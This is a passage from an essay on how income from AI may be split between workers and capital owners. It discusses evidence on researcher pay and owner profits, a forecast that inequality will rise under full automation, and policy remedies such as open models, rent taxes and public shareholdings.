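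Owner-managers raise the same difficulty. In *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (2019), Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick used tax records that link 11 million American firms to their owners. They studied businesses whose profits go straight onto the owner's tax return, such as medical practices and consultancies, and found that profits fell by about three-quarters when an owner retired or died early.

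Smith and colleagues therefore treat three-quarters of such profit as a return on the owner's skills and contacts, and conclude that most top earners live mainly off their own work. Some of the fall in profit after an owner's sudden death could instead come from the disruption it causes. But the fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rich mostly collect income from machines, or from knowledge that companies have already extracted from people. That kind of income should continue after an owner dies, as Nvidia's profits do when a shareholder dies.

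The same method could test premise 3. If AI models come to contain the surgeon's or consultant's knowledge, profits should fall less when the owner is gone.

### What AI companies pay for people

AI companies have been paying some people very large sums, which they wouldn't need to do if their models already contained everything important. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI's stock pay that year averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees. That comes to about $6 billion, or 46% of its revenue.

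The sale of Windsurf, which made AI coding tools, came close to putting separate prices on people and on what they had built. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers and to take a non-exclusive licence to its technology. A few days later another company, Cognition, bought the rest, including the product, the brand and most of the staff, reportedly for about a tenth as much. The comparison is imperfect because Google's money also bought out investors and Windsurf was worth less once its leaders had gone. That loss of value is also a sign of how much the company depended on them.

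AI researchers are also paid highly because their ideas affect so much equipment. Meta spent about $70 billion on capital projects in 2025, so someone who could make that equipment 1% more productive would be worth about $700 million to it. Many AI researchers work in California, which doesn't enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Rival companies can therefore bid for them, so the researchers keep more of the rent.

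The figure is smaller at Anthropic, where the gap between reported and adjusted results for the third quarter of 2026 implies share-based pay of roughly $1 billion, about 6% of revenue and a tenth of what the company spent on computing. The true amount may be higher, because companies often don't record share awards that depend on a stock-market listing until the listing happens.

There are also few such researchers. If 10,000 of them earned $5 million each, they would receive $50 billion a year, about a fifth of Nvidia's annual profit and 0.2% of the income of American nonfarm business. The company owns the knowledge in its current model, but a few workers still hold part of the knowledge needed to make the next one. They can charge a great deal for it because the company will need that model soon. They take most of this pay in shares, so they become owners too.

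### The claim that inequality would keep growing

Trammell and Patel consider a world in which machines can do all work, though they don't say when that will come. They argue that returns on capital fall today as it accumulates because capital needs workers to use it. A third hammer, for example, adds little for someone with two hands. Machines that need no workers would remove this limit. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, and incomes would become about as unequal as ownership.

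Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for listed shares. Poorer families' wealth is largely in their homes, which would not help produce robots or computing power. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income could reach about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

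It could then keep rising, because the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and both earn 10% a year on it, but the first reinvests 80% of those earnings and the second 50%. Their fortunes grow by 8% and 5% a year, so the ratio between them doubles about every 25 years. After a century, the first family is about 17 times as rich as the second.

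This forecast holds only if machines can replace workers much more easily than they have in the past. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* points out that most estimates of how easily they can do so are far below what the forecast requires. Trammell and Patel accept those estimates as a description of history, but disagree with the paper about whether history is a guide to machines that can do everything. No estimate from past data can settle that question. Demand for goods made by people could also keep labour's share of income up, though Trammell doubts that it will.

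Ben Thompson, of the newsletter Stratechery, disputes a different assumption. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he thinks it is contradictory to imagine that AI will dominate everything while property law stays the same. He also expects people to invent new work, as they did when they were no longer needed on farms. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic debates about AI rest on unstated assumptions, some of them false. Thompson's point about property is a good reason to distrust a forecast that runs for centuries, but it isn't reassuring, because whatever replaced today's property law might be no more equal.

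### Remedies, and the premise each would change

Some remedies would weaken the owners' ability to exclude others (premise 4). Other remedies would spread the income more widely without changing that ability (premise 5). Paying people for their data would act on premise 3 but raise little money. If Trammell and Patel are right, only the remedies aimed at premise 5 would help much, because their forecast doesn't depend on anyone controlling knowledge.

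| Remedy | Premise | An example by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | 4 | Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open model, in September 2025 |
| Interoperability rules | 4 | The European Union's Data Act began to apply in September 2025 |
| Competition law | 4 | An American court ordered Google to share some search data in September 2025 |
| Taxes on rents | 5 | Many countries have a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals |
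| Public or universal shareholdings | 5 | The United States launched investment accounts for children in July 2026 |

A good open model limits what any company can charge for an equivalent one, and a government can pay for it without working out who is earning a rent. But somebody still has to pay for the next model, and private companies will invest less if a free copy soon follows. The same problem appears in the *Robots Are Us* simulations, in which free code left coders worse off. Also, nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous. And if chips are the scarce input, free models may just leave more money for the owners of chips.

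Interoperability rules make changing supplier easier. Halving a customer's switching costs would halve the extra that its present supplier can charge. The Data Act lets the owner of an internet-connected boiler pass its data to a competing repair firm, so the boiler company would lose its monopoly on those readings, though not on its technicians' notes. The Act also requires cloud companies to make switching easier. Such rules work best for files with a standard format, and are much harder to write for what an AI agent has learned from two years of working with a customer's staff.

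Competition law can deal with exclusion directly. The Google order limits the company's exclusive contracts, including those for its Gemini assistant, and gives rivals some of the data that helped Google stay ahead of them. But the government sued in 2020, the order came five years later, and Google appealed in January 2026, while a leading AI model keeps its lead for only a few months. Courts may also punish a company that is large because it is better. And when competition cuts profits, most of the benefit goes to customers instead of the workers who lost income.

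A tax on a pure rent does little harm, because the input would still be there without the rent. On Ricardo's best land, which earns a rent of 10 quarters of corn, a tax of 4 leaves the landlord with 6. He can't do better by leaving the land unused, and he can't charge the farmer more, because the farmer could move to land that earns no rent. The same amount of corn reaches the market at the same price.

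AI models are different because a company has to pay for them before it knows whether they will succeed. Suppose training one costs $1 billion and has a one-in-four chance of bringing in $5 billion after running costs. On average it brings in $1.25 billion, so it is worth training. A 40% tax on the $4 billion profit of a successful model takes $1.6 billion, or $400 million on average. That exceeds the expected gain of $250 million, so the company doesn't train the model.

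The tax works if the government shares the losses too. It could refund 40% of the cost at the start and take 40% of whatever the model brings in. The company's expected gain would fall from $250 million to $150 million, but the project would still be worth doing. The United States has moved partway toward this system. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of equipment and domestic research immediately, but they generally have to set losses against later profits instead of getting a refund.

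Owners can also move patents and models to countries with lower taxes. The 15% global minimum tax is meant to discourage this. It exempts some profit based on a company's payroll and physical assets, so it falls most heavily on profits from intangible assets. In January 2026, however, the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the tax's main rules. Those groups include most of the leading AI companies.

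Trammell and Patel think taxing rents wouldn't be enough, because natural resources earn only about 5% of world income and a tax can't take more than that. They favour high, progressive taxes on capital itself, agreed between countries, even though these would discourage saving and slow growth. They see a better case for taxing large inheritances, because about half of what people leave is money they expected to live long enough to spend.

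A government that owns shares in companies does not need to decide whether a profit is rent, and it earns income whether the winners own models, chips or robots. Norway's oil fund holds about $2 trillion for fewer than six million people. A fund would need about $8.5 trillion to pay every American $1,000 a year from a 4% return. That is nearly 8% of the $111 trillion of shares recorded in the Federal Reserve's *L.224 Corporate equities* (2026).

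The American children's accounts are far smaller. The government puts in $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028, which would grow to about $2,400 by age 18 at a real return of 5%. Larger funds bring the risk that politicians will choose investments to please supporters, or will protect companies the state partly owns from competition.

A problem for any such scheme is that share prices already include the rents investors expect. A fund that buys Anthropic at $83 earns only a normal return unless the company does better than they expect. To capture those rents, the public would have to own the shares before their price rose, or take them as a tax.
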